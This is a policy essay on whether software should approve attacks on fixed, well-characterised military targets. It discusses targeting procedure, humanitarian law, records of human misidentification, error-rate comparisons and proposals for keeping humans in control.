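# Should AI make attack decisions against fixed, well-characterised targets?

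## What it means for AI to decide an attack on a fixed target

A fixed target is an object that does not move and whose location an armed force knows before it attacks, such as a missile silo, a radar station or a command building. Intelligence staffs keep a record of each target that includes a characterisation, their judgement of what the object is, what the enemy uses it for and what surrounds it. Software already does part of this work by finding objects in satellite images, labelling them and ranking them. The dispute is over the attack decision, which is the choice to use force against a particular object. Some people would let software make that decision when the target is fixed and well characterised, while others want to require a person's approval or have the law forbid software from deciding.

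### From image to strike

Suppose a satellite passes over an air-defence site, a radar with missile launchers in prepared positions around it. Recognition software scans the image and marks the patch of ground where an object of interest seems to lie, a step called detection. In the next step, classification, the software labels the patch, perhaps as a particular model of surface-to-air missile battery, and gives a confidence score. An analyst then compares the label with older images and other intelligence.

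The best-known system of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to an April 2026 Newsmax explainer, Maven now combines satellite feeds with other sensor data and intelligence on enemy forces, turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow and presents a commander with options. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the programme, told Hendrix for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) uses Maven's main platform.

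If the analysts accept the label, the site goes into a target database. *CJCSI 3370.01*, a US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on target development, provides for an electronic folder on each target, for vetting and validation, and for removing targets from the lists. Vetting checks that the intelligence is sound, and validation checks that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Lawyers advise, and specialists estimate the harm a given weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. The 2013 edition of the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publication 3-60* treats this collateral damage estimate as part of the targeting process.

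A commander with the necessary authority then approves the attack. Staff assign a weapon and pass it the coordinates, and a crew releases it. A sensor on the weapon or a person watching a live feed may make one more check before impact, although some weapons don't allow this.

A fixed site can be struck months or years after it was imaged. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting*, has separate chapters on deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, and dynamic targeting, which deals with objects found too late to include in the plan. Fixed targets mostly fall under deliberate targeting, so in principle people have time to examine them, but that time can shrink in practice. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to media reports cited by Newsmax, these included a school in a building that had once been part of a military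 complex. US Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds, though Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason for the number of strikes.

### Four points at which a machine could decide

Software could make any of four decisions in this sequence: whether the object is a target of a given type, whether it goes on the target list, whether to attack it, and whether the weapon, once in flight, continues or breaks off.

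Identifying an object's type is a factual judgement that other evidence can show to be right or wrong. Software that labels a water-treatment plant as a missile site has produced a false positive. Even if the label is correct, whether anyone should attack the object is a separate question.

Listing an object goes a step further, because it puts the object in front of people who choose what to strike. Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human decision-maker is called a decision support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes an Israeli example, Gospel, which uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to nominate buildings, bridges, tunnels and power installations. Israel says that a human operator must approve every destructive action before the coordinates go to a weapon. Wood and colleagues think such systems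 are more troubling than software that only processes intelligence, because people can offload a serious choice onto them. They also warn of automation bias, in which the way a recommendation appears on a screen may incline an operator to accept it.

Approval is the step that decides the attack. Every output before it is a description or a proposal, which a person can choose not to act on.

Whether the last check before impact is a decision to attack depends on what the machine may do with the result. If a person has approved the strike and the software can only call it off, the machine has a veto, and its errors result in missed strikes. But if the weapon is allowed to search the area for another object when it finds the launchers gone, and hits that instead, the machine has chosen a target that nobody approved.

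The phrase "AI decides the attack" is clear enough. It means that no person judges the particular object before force is used against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, rejects any talk of machines making decisions. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, holds that a human being always decides to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. There is some truth in this, as somebody always configures the software and switches it on, but that person need not have judged the particular object.

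### A weapon sent to a place and a weapon that chooses

Much of the public argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which the ICRC defines as weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The weapon's sensors trigger a strike when something in the environment fits a generalised target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly which object the weapon will hit, or when, or where. A weapon is not autonomous in this sense just because it navigates by itself or "locks on" to a target that a person has already defined.

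Two weapons could attack the air-defence site, but only one requires a person to have chosen that site as the target. A cruise missile carries the site's coordinates and compares the view from its camera with a stored picture to find the right spot. However sophisticated the matching, a person chose the object and the missile only has to find it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon, has been able since the early 1990s to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters. Its operator chooses an area and a type of signal, and the weapon strikes whichever radar gives off that signal. Both weapons might do the same damage, but with the Harpy nobody need have known about that particular radar beforehand.

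American policy makes nearly the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles and missiles that lock on after launch qualify if crews use them in a way that maximises the chance that the seeker encounters only the selected targets. A particular formation of tanks can count as a specific group, but a model of tank cannot. The Congressional Research Service equates the semi-autonomous category with a "human in the loop". It distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can halt the weapon, and a human "out of the loop".

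Fixed targets such as silos have the advantage that they cannot scatter. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. A fixed site can still contain targets that move, such as launchers at an air-defence site. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia, where the aircraft could have moved. Operators picked out the final targets on their screens, and each drone could use onboard computer vision to continue if it lost its radio link.

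Some product descriptions don't make clear whether a weapon is homing or autonomous. According to an account quoted by Wood and colleagues, the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile has an algorithm, trained on more than 800,000 image frames, that can "automatically capture fixed targets in case of emergency without operator intervention". This is homing if the missile regains an object the operator has already picked, but if the missile picks the object itself, it is an autonomous weapon while that mode lasts. Wood and colleagues also question the training, because 800,000 frames would make under ten hours of film. The comparison is loose, since they suppose that the developers selected still frames with care, and such frames could show far more variety than continuous footage.

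### Why approval is the disputed step

An attacker who already knows where a target is has little need for a weapon that searches for it, because coordinates are usually enough. For fixed targets, the contested step is therefore usually approval of the attack, which can take place in software long before launch.

Suppose the software classifies the air-defence site, finds no civilian buildings within a set distance, calculates a confidence score above a set threshold, and marks the site as approved. Three weeks later, a crew loads the approved coordinates into an ordinary missile and fires it. Under the ICRC's definition, the missile is not autonomous, because its target was set before launch. The ICRC's paper also excludes decision support systems, and the American directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Yet no person, including the crew, has judged whether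 to attack this site.

The directive contains a possible answer. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected, and the directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". If software selected the target, the missile would no longer fit the description, and a strict reader could say that the software and missile together are an autonomous weapon system. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon would read its own text this way. Just Security's article points out that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after weapons are aimed, which may strain policies centred on the weapon. The ICRC would not treat the gap in definitions as a gap in the law, because people must determine whether an attack is lawful, whatever tools they use.

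### What the approver has to judge

Three legal ideas define that task. They belong to international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs the conduct of war.

The target must be a military objective. An object is one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use. Radars, warships and tanks are military by nature. A hill may qualify through its location, a bridge through its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel through its use while troops sleep there. When the troops leave, the hotel becomes a civilian object again. The air-defence site is both fixed and military by nature, but many fixed targets are ordinary buildings that count as military only because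 of what people do inside them, and an image of the roof may not show this.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the expected harm and the expected advantage can change while the target stays in place. Families may move in next door, or the front may shift and leave a radar with nothing to defend.

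The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. It covers the choice of weapon, warnings where circumstances permit, and cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. In the ICRC's view, the information must be up to date until launch and, so far as feasible, during the attack, so instructions issued in advance are not sufficient alone. This is the main difficulty with relying on an approval that has been in a database for three weeks.

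### Four answers

Supporters of limited delegation would let software approve an attack only when the target is one of a few listed types of installation and the software's confidence is above a set level. Below that level, the software would make no decision and refer the case to a person, which engineers call abstention. Supporters argue that if such a system makes fewer wrongful strikes than people do, requiring a person to decide leads to avoidable deaths.

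Others want a person to decide each attack after looking at the particular target. Official policy is vaguer. The American directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive's earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Nations expert group on these weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase makes clear whether a commander who approves a rule covering a hundred sites has exercised that judgement or must still look at each site.

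The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about any revision that limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law.

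A third camp wants binding legal limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls for national laws and a treaty that both prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on duration, area and scale and with effective human supervision. An isolated air-defence site is close to the kind of target that such a treaty would still allow. The treaty might not cover software that approves targets for ordinary missiles at all, unless its drafters regulate more than the weapon itself.

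The remaining answer is to refuse on moral grounds. People who hold this view object to letting a machine make a choice about killing, and a lower error rate would not change their minds. Their objection still applies when the target is an object such as a radar station, because it usually has a crew.

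## The case for delegation: fewer errors than human operators

The case for letting software approve attacks on fixed targets rests on a comparison of mistakes. Supporters accept that a recognition system will sometimes label the wrong object. They reply that people do so too, for reasons that training only partly removes, and that for a few kinds of installation a machine could do it less often. The argument runs as follows:

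1. The harm to reduce is the wrongful strike, which hits something that is not a lawful target or kills civilians whom nobody expected to be there.
2. People misidentify targets because they are tired, stressed or hurried, or because they see what they expect to see.
3. For a short list of distinctive objects, such as missile silos and large fixed radars, a tested recognition system makes fewer of these mistakes.
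4. A commander who can choose between two ways of deciding should choose the one that makes fewer mistakes.

The commander should let the system decide whether to attack fixed, well-characterised targets. The strongest evidence for this concerns human error. But the argument fails unless machines also do better than trained analysts in controlled tests, which evidence of human error alone doesn't establish.

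### Who makes the argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the argument its best-known form in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expects robots to behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in doubtful cases where a soldier might shoot first, and it feels neither fear nor anger. Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. Not needing to protect itself gives a machine little advantage against fixed targets, because an analyst who reviews a missile site from an office isn't under fire. But the analyst may still interpret new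 information to fit what the file has led them to expect.

Larry Lewis analyses US operations at CNA, an American research organisation. In *Redefining Human Control* (CNA 2018), he draws on casualty records to argue that the UN talks on autonomous weapons had fixed on the "trigger pull" and should look at outcomes instead, above all how often forces hit civilians or their own side by mistake. He adds that if autonomous weapons made such mistakes less often than other weapons, the law might oblige states to use them as a precaution. A CNA news release (2018) quotes him telling an audience at the Geneva talks that "you can actually create better humanitarian outcomes with AI".

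However, Lewis doesn't recommend handing over the attack decision. He concludes that human judgement remains essential, but that commanders should exercise it throughout planning and targeting, not only in the last second. For autonomous weapons, he suggests a "crawl-walk-run approach" that begins where civilians are rare or easy to tell apart, such as under water and in air defence. He names missiles, tactical aircraft and armoured vehicles as easier target types. He doesn't mention fixed installations, although an isolated silo seems to fit his reasoning at least as well as an armoured vehicle does.

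The American government made a similar argument that spring in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN expert group. The paper lists five ways these technologies could spare civilians. Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves. Software could make commanders more aware of civilians, predict a weapon's effects better, and automate the identification, selection and engagement of targets. Robots and sensors could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. The paper urges states to encourage this innovation and not to "stigmatize or ban" it.

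In most of the paper's examples of automated targeting, somebody has already chosen the object to hit. One is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, a fixed target that survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The new bombs reduced misses, but nobody had doubted what the bridge was, so the example is not evidence that software is better than people at judging what to attack. The Sensor-Fuzed Weapon comes closer to such evidence, because its submunitions use their own sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles instead of scattering unguided.

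The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). According to CNA, they argue that states must make the risk from these weapons as low as the available technology allows, and that no moral dilemma remains if noncombatants face less risk from them than from human combatants. They ask whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, which is a stricter test than counting the lives saved. A system that killed fewer civilians overall could still fail this test if it put one group, such as people living beside a radar, in more danger than before. Other philosophers deny that fewer errors would settle the moral question.

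David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons, with responsible design and control measures, can "enhance the ethical use of force", and that attempts to ban them are counterproductive.

Several restatements of this argument from 2025 and 2026 stop short of delegation. In June 2025 Palantir, a contractor on the Pentagon's Maven system, demonstrated software that searches several datasets for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. One of its engineers is quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* as saying that targeting is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) goes further towards using autonomous weapons. He calls on the Pentagon to reframe the debate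 about human involvement, and lists three missions for these weapons: "critical-target engagement", protection and terrain denial.

The most direct restatement of this case followed the strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the blogger benvanroo argues that a language model could have prevented the strike by checking the target record against newer sources. The post assumes that 3 to 5 per cent of targeting decisions lead to an incident with civilian casualties and that AI makes targeting 5 to 8 per cent more accurate, which would mean roughly two to four fewer incidents per thousand decisions. Benvanroo calls this estimate rough, and nobody has measured the assumed improvement in accuracy. Under the post's proposal, the software would return doubtful targets to a person for review, so the argument supports using AI to check targets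 but not to approve them.

### The record of human error

Much of the evidence comes from Afghanistan, where CNA analysts used operational records and, when available, press and civil society reports to work out why US and allied forces had harmed civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) draw on about 2,000 incidents from this and later conflicts. They report that in about half the cases in Afghanistan, forces attacked civilians they had mistaken for the enemy. The US military had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target.

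Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish two kinds of misidentification. In a misperception, people seem threatening because of their appearance or behaviour. In a misassociation, correct information about a real target is attached to the wrong person or place.

A misperception in Kunar province in May 2011 shows how expectation can distort what soldiers see. According to CNA, American soldiers at an observation post had been attacked every day for a week when they saw figures digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One of the figures had what looked like a slung weapon. The soldiers' commander approved an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass for their animals with sickles. The attack killed one and wounded four.

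Some mistaken attacks happen even when operators have time to watch the target. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. Imagery analysts elsewhere had told the drone crew that children were present, but the ground forces who made the decision never heard this. The analysts had read the video correctly, so better recognition would not have been enough without better communication.

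Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, US forces had eight hours of drone footage of a white Toyota that they believed was carrying a bomb. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) examines this strike and three other American and Israeli operations in which military investigators blamed a misreading of aerial images. Krebs chose cases with public investigations and calls the evidence anecdotal, so it can't show how common such errors are. Lewis, who has analysed thousands of strikes, said in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that he had seen the patterns of the Kabul strike "over and over again".

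*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) reports the results of a New York Times investigation into how much the official record leaves out. The newspaper obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reports on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018 (WNYC Studios, *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*). Its staff analysed the reports together. They also visited more than 100 casualty sites and interviewed survivors (New America, *The Civilian Casualty Files*, 2021).

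In a July 2016 attack on fixed targets, US special operations forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. The Press Democrat's reprint, *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, says they hit houses where farmers and their families were sheltering, killing more than 120 villagers.

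In an earlier ground survey, Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 airstrikes in a sample area of northern Iraq. GIJN, an organisation of investigative journalists, reports that they found one strike in five had killed a civilian, a rate 31 times higher than the Pentagon claimed. The finding strengthens the view that people make many wrongful strikes, but it also weakens any claim to know the human error rate from military files. If engineers had scored a recognition system against those files, they might have counted Tokhar as a correct identification.

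The attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 is the best-known case of a crew matching the wrong building to a description. An American AC-130 gunship had orders to attack a building that the Taliban had taken over. The crew had taken off early without a full briefing, and had left their usual orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. When they entered the correct coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had from the ground, and attacked the hospital, killing 42 people. The US military published its main findings in November 2015 and its investigation report the following April.

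When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, its sensors pointed to the intended building, but the crew trusted the description instead. Shortly before firing, they sent headquarters the coordinates of their target. These matched an entry on the no-strike list, but the staff did not notice the match. Investigators also cited fatigue and a high tempo of operations.

The Kunduz strike supports the argument better than most of the Afghan cases, because a hospital is a fixed object and its location was on file. A simple check of coordinates against the no-strike list could have stopped the attack. It is less clear that a recognition system should have had authority to approve an attack, because the intended target was also a large building and software might not have been able to tell from the buildings' outlines which one held fighters.

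### Why fixed objects are the strongest case

Whether a soldier may lawfully shoot a person can depend on what that person is doing and whether they are wounded or surrendering. A farmer and a fighter may look the same from the air. In Gaza in July 2014, Israeli drone operators mistook several children on a beach for Hamas operatives, and Krebs records that the attack killed four of them. To avoid such an error, a system would have to judge behaviour and intention as well as shape.

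Identifying a silo does not require judging anyone's intentions. A silo also stays in place, so analysts can collect images of it in different seasons and from different angles, and can confirm the label with other intelligence. Engineers can then test their software against these confirmed labels. A decision about a silo is usually not needed within seconds, so the system can refer a case to a person without leaving soldiers exposed during the review.

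The commander also knows about the object beforehand, unlike Harpy's operator. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) treats selecting targets the operator didn't know of when activating the weapon as a separate use of autonomy.

These advantages apply only to objects that are military by nature and don't look like anything else, not to ordinary buildings such as the houses at Tokhar, even though those are also fixed.

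### The conditions for delegation

Six conditions for handing the decision to AI emerge from the proponents' reasoning and the failures they cite, although no proponent sets out all six as a test.

The system should have a closed list of target types. If it may approve attacks only on particular models of radar or missile launcher, engineers can test it on each one, and it can't approve an attack on a warehouse that merely resembles a military store. CNA similarly warns against expecting a system designed to recognise aircraft and missiles to perform well against people.

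Tests should cover the conditions in which forces will use the system. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the battery to its operating mode without checking the track information, and the system fired automatically within seconds, killing the pilot. Lewis considers air defence one of the easier settings for autonomy, but warns that friendly fire remains a risk there. He also expects traditional test methods to be unsuitable for systems that change as they learn, since results for one version would be weak evidence of how the next will perform.

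Testing the software alone is not enough. Lewis describes an earlier study in Afghanistan which found that drones had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times higher than manned aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. He blames a complex command structure and poor exchange of information, and notes that the result comes from one period and setting. A recognition system could likewise do well on test images but badly as part of a targeting process.

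A confidence threshold lets the software abstain when it is unsure. Without one, it must label every object, even one that is blurred or half-hidden. The threshold is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the objects it labels with 99 per cent confidence are labelled correctly. A higher threshold should reduce false positives but will leave people more cases to decide. American policy has a comparable rule about time. According to the US working paper, a weapon that can't complete an attack in the intended period must break off or ask the operator for further input.

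The imagery must be recent because a correct label can become outdated. Lewis and Ilachinski observe that no standard process checks whether an estimate of civilian harm still holds at the time of the attack. They propose software that compares the older images with the latest ones and reports differences, such as extra vehicles near a building. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American no-strike list can also be out of date, which is why Palantir sees a use for newer sources such as phone locations and social media.

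Questions of proportionality, which a recognition system can't answer, seldom arise when civilians are unlikely to be nearby. But civilians may be present without being seen. Lewis and Ilachinski cite incidents in which families were hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting, and they point out that militaries don't refine their casualty models against actual results. Deptula gives the example of a Chinese commander in a deeply buried command centre far from civilians. He thinks collateral damage would not be an issue there, so software for finding civilians would add little.

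The last condition is that the attack can still be aborted, because even a recent image can't show who will arrive while it is under way. In recent US operations, people or vehicles moving unnoticed into the target area were among the leading causes of civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that by the time operators saw them, it was often too late to cancel the attack or steer the weapon to a safer place. Drone operators tend to zoom in just before an attack, which makes it harder to see anyone entering the area. Software could keep watching the wider area and raise an alert, but this helps only if the weapon can still be diverted and there is a safe place to send it.

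### When a lower error rate is a reason to delegate

If a system meets all six conditions, having a lower error rate than human operators supports delegation only when both rates measure the same thing. Lewis and Ilachinski divide the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes, while a recognition test usually measures the share of images labelled incorrectly, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

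Identifying a target correctly also doesn't mean that civilians are safe. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* distinguishes harm that an attacker foresees and accepts from harm due to misidentification, unnoticed civilians or unexpected effects of a weapon. A recognition system mainly addresses misidentification. In 2017 the US-led coalition bombed a bridge over the Euphrates at Raqqa. It had identified the bridge correctly, which would count as a success in a recognition test, and there were no reports of civilian deaths in the strike. But the bridge carried the city's main water pipeline, and CNA cites an estimate that 200,000 people lost their safe water supply.

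Lewis and benvanroo both use the comparison with self-driving cars, whose safety relative to human drivers can depend on whether all crashes are counted or only those where the car was at fault. Lewis cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars were five times more likely to crash than ordinary cars but were never at fault. benvanroo cites newer data from Waymo, whose cars had 85 per cent fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. Researchers could make that comparison because they had crash and mileage data for both groups. benvanroo points out that the targeting community has published nothing comparable.

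Comparing error rates also requires that the errors do similar harm. Mistaken strikes on an empty shed and a full hospital each count as one false positive, though the first may kill nobody and the second dozens. Software errors may cluster. If a model confuses one design of water-treatment plant with a missile site, it may repeat the error wherever that design appears. Ten wrongful strikes on water plants in one region could do far more damage than ten unrelated mistakes. People can share an error too, for example if they rely on the same faulty record, so the difference is one of degree and needs testing.

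Human and machine error rates are hard to compare, mainly because people and machines may not face the same kind of case. Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), written for the US Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but says it often happened in self-defence, when troops thought somebody was about to attack. In the major fighting in Iraq in 2003, by contrast, Iraqi forces generally wore uniforms, used military equipment and stayed away from civilian areas, though there were exceptions. Lewis could find no Pentagon assessment of civilian casualties in that campaign, but he cites an independent one that found pre-planned US attacks "relatively effective" at limiting them. The main concerns were hurried attacks on leaders in cities.

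A planned strike on a known missile site is more like those pre-planned attacks than a firefight in Kunar. The site is easy for people to assess for the same reasons it is easy for software, so an error rate from Afghanistan probably overstates how often analysts would make mistakes about such a site.

A recognition system's error rate should be compared with the human error rate on the same kind of target, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people decide 1,000 attacks, of which 500 are planned strikes on surveyed installations and 500 are urgent strikes on people and vehicles. If 5 of the planned strikes and 50 of the urgent ones are wrongful, the overall human error rate is 5.5 per cent. A system with an error rate of 2 per cent on installations looks much better, but the human error rate on installations is only 1 per cent. Handing the planned strikes to the system would therefore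 raise the number of wrongful ones from 5 to 10.

The same reasoning applies to abstention. Let *c* be the share of all cases that the system decides, *m* its error rate on those cases, and *h* the error rate of people on the same cases. If people decide the remaining cases as well as they did before, delegation changes the overall error rate by *c* × (*m* − *h*). Delegation therefore reduces wrongful strikes only when *m* is smaller than *h*. In the example, the change is 0.5 × (2% − 1%), an increase of half a percentage point. A system that decides only the clear cases will have a low error rate, but people might also have done well on those cases.

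The trial that benvanroo proposes would answer part of this objection. Independent researchers would have staff assess the same past targeting files with and without a language model, then compare how often each method missed outdated information or wrongly judged whether civilians were present. To test delegation, the researchers would need to add a third arm in which the software decided alone. They would also need to establish what had really been at each site, by visiting some of them if necessary, because the military's files might list the dead as fighters even if they were civilians.

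## The case for a human decision on every attack

People who want a human decision on every attack argue that fixed targets leave time for one. A missile silo or a buried command centre will still be there in an hour, and probably next week, so a commander loses very little by waiting for somebody to examine the target. If that person finds a mistake, the wait prevents a wrongful strike. Software's main advantage at the approval stage is speed, which matters least when the target can't leave, so delegating the decision would remove a check and gain little.

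American staffs usually carry out deliberate targeting 24 to 96 hours before an operation, according to *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff). Dynamic targeting allows much less time, and *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) links it to some of the worst mistakes. The paper reports that most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen happened during dynamic targeting, and it puts the Kunduz strike in the same category. The hospitals had reported their positions and were on no-strike lists, but such lists may not work well at short notice. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that armed forces already use "tactical patience", a deliberately slower tempo, to reduce civilian casualties.

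Waiting can be dangerous, because an air-defence radar endangers aircraft every day it operates. An attack on a silo that is about to launch can't wait at all, even though the silo is a fixed target. Time also helps only if the person uses it to learn something that wasn't already in the file. The drone crew in Uruzgan had hours to look and still got it wrong. A new image or a second source is more likely to change the decision than another look at the same label.

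### Who holds this position

The Pentagon says humans already make these decisions. In spring 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, also quotes a Pentagon official who said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command. These statements identify who has authority, but not how long that person spends on each target or what evidence they see. Legal experts told Lyngaas that faster decisions raise new questions about when and how often a person needs to be involved.

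Senior officers also say that AI informs their decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Cooper's reason for keeping people in charge while using AI is speed, which is separate from the argument about waiting. Even if a person approves every attack, that person may have very little time to decide.

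Probasco, Burtell and colleagues argue in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that AI should support commanders but can't replace human judgement. They point out that models tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on, and that no amount of data removes all uncertainty about what an enemy will do. They consider narrow tools easier to test than broad ones, which suggests that software for recognising silos would be among the safer kinds. Their remedies concern people more than software: qualifications for operators, regular certification of units, an AI safety officer in each unit, and records of any harm the systems cause.

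### The West Point design

Some military researchers accept that people can't check every step, and would reserve human attention for doubtful cases and the final decision. Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose a way to do this. They expect that in a major war, software will scan satellite data and find up to thousands of possible targets in seconds. If an analyst has to inspect each one, some targets may move or attack before the analyst reaches them.

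Their solution is a controller that selects which steps a person must check. Its inputs are the recognition software's confidence in its label and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. Each can be low, moderate or high, and a rule assigns a level of human involvement to each of the nine combinations. Human involvement is greatest when confidence and tolerance are both low, and least when both are high.

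The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories, so a small change in confidence doesn't abruptly remove a check. Suppose the commander's tolerance is 33 out of 100, halfway between low and moderate, and the software's confidence is 66 out of 100, halfway between moderate and high. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller scores minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, and takes the weighted average. If one rule gave minimum involvement, two gave moderate and one gave maximum, the average would be 0.5, which counts as moderate involvement because it is between 0.25 and 0.75.

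At the maximum level, a person verifies the output of every stage before the target moves to the next. At the minimum level, software detects the target, matches it to a weapon and estimates the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and nobody has to review its output until the end. The moderate level works the same way, except that a person inspects any confidence score or risk estimate that fails a strict threshold. At all three levels, an officer makes the final decision to attack.

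Lowrance and colleagues' examples of high risk tolerance are intense battles in open terrain and troops about to be overrun. A commander planning a strike on an isolated radar has less reason to set a high risk tolerance, so the design, if used as intended, would keep more of the human checks for fixed targets than for mobile ones.

The design relies heavily on the final approval. Lowrance and colleagues think commanders can skip some earlier inspections partly because an officer will review the target at the end. But that officer may receive a file that nobody has checked, and may assume that the earlier stages would have caught any mistake. A high confidence score offers little reassurance if the image is unlike the software's training images. In Lowrance and colleagues' example, software trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with partly concealed ones in winter.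 They leave experiments with the controller to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it directs human attention to the right cases.

### When approval is nominal

A person can approve an attack without judging it. The American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote this statement in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, where they discuss two kinds of control. Direct control concerns how far the system depends on a person, who may for example be able to override it. Indirect control comes from trust in how the system performs. The delegation added that automation can implement human judgement. On that view, a commander who tests and approves one rule for a whole class of sites may have exercised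 judgement.

The ICRC warns that when one system combines steps that people used to perform separately, the only decision left to the user may be whether to trust the output. Maven has moved in this direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it replaced eight or nine systems and that people used to move detections between them by hand. Commanders can now choose a target and the forces to strike it by clicking on a screen. The manual transfers were slow, but each one gave somebody a chance to notice a wrong label.

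Probasco and colleagues cite press reports about Gospel and Lavender, another Israeli targeting system. According to the reports, staff oversaw the recommendations extensively before October 2023, but one source said that afterwards "we didn't go through them one by one". Israel's statement that an operator approves every strike could still be true, because approving a target takes less work than reviewing it.

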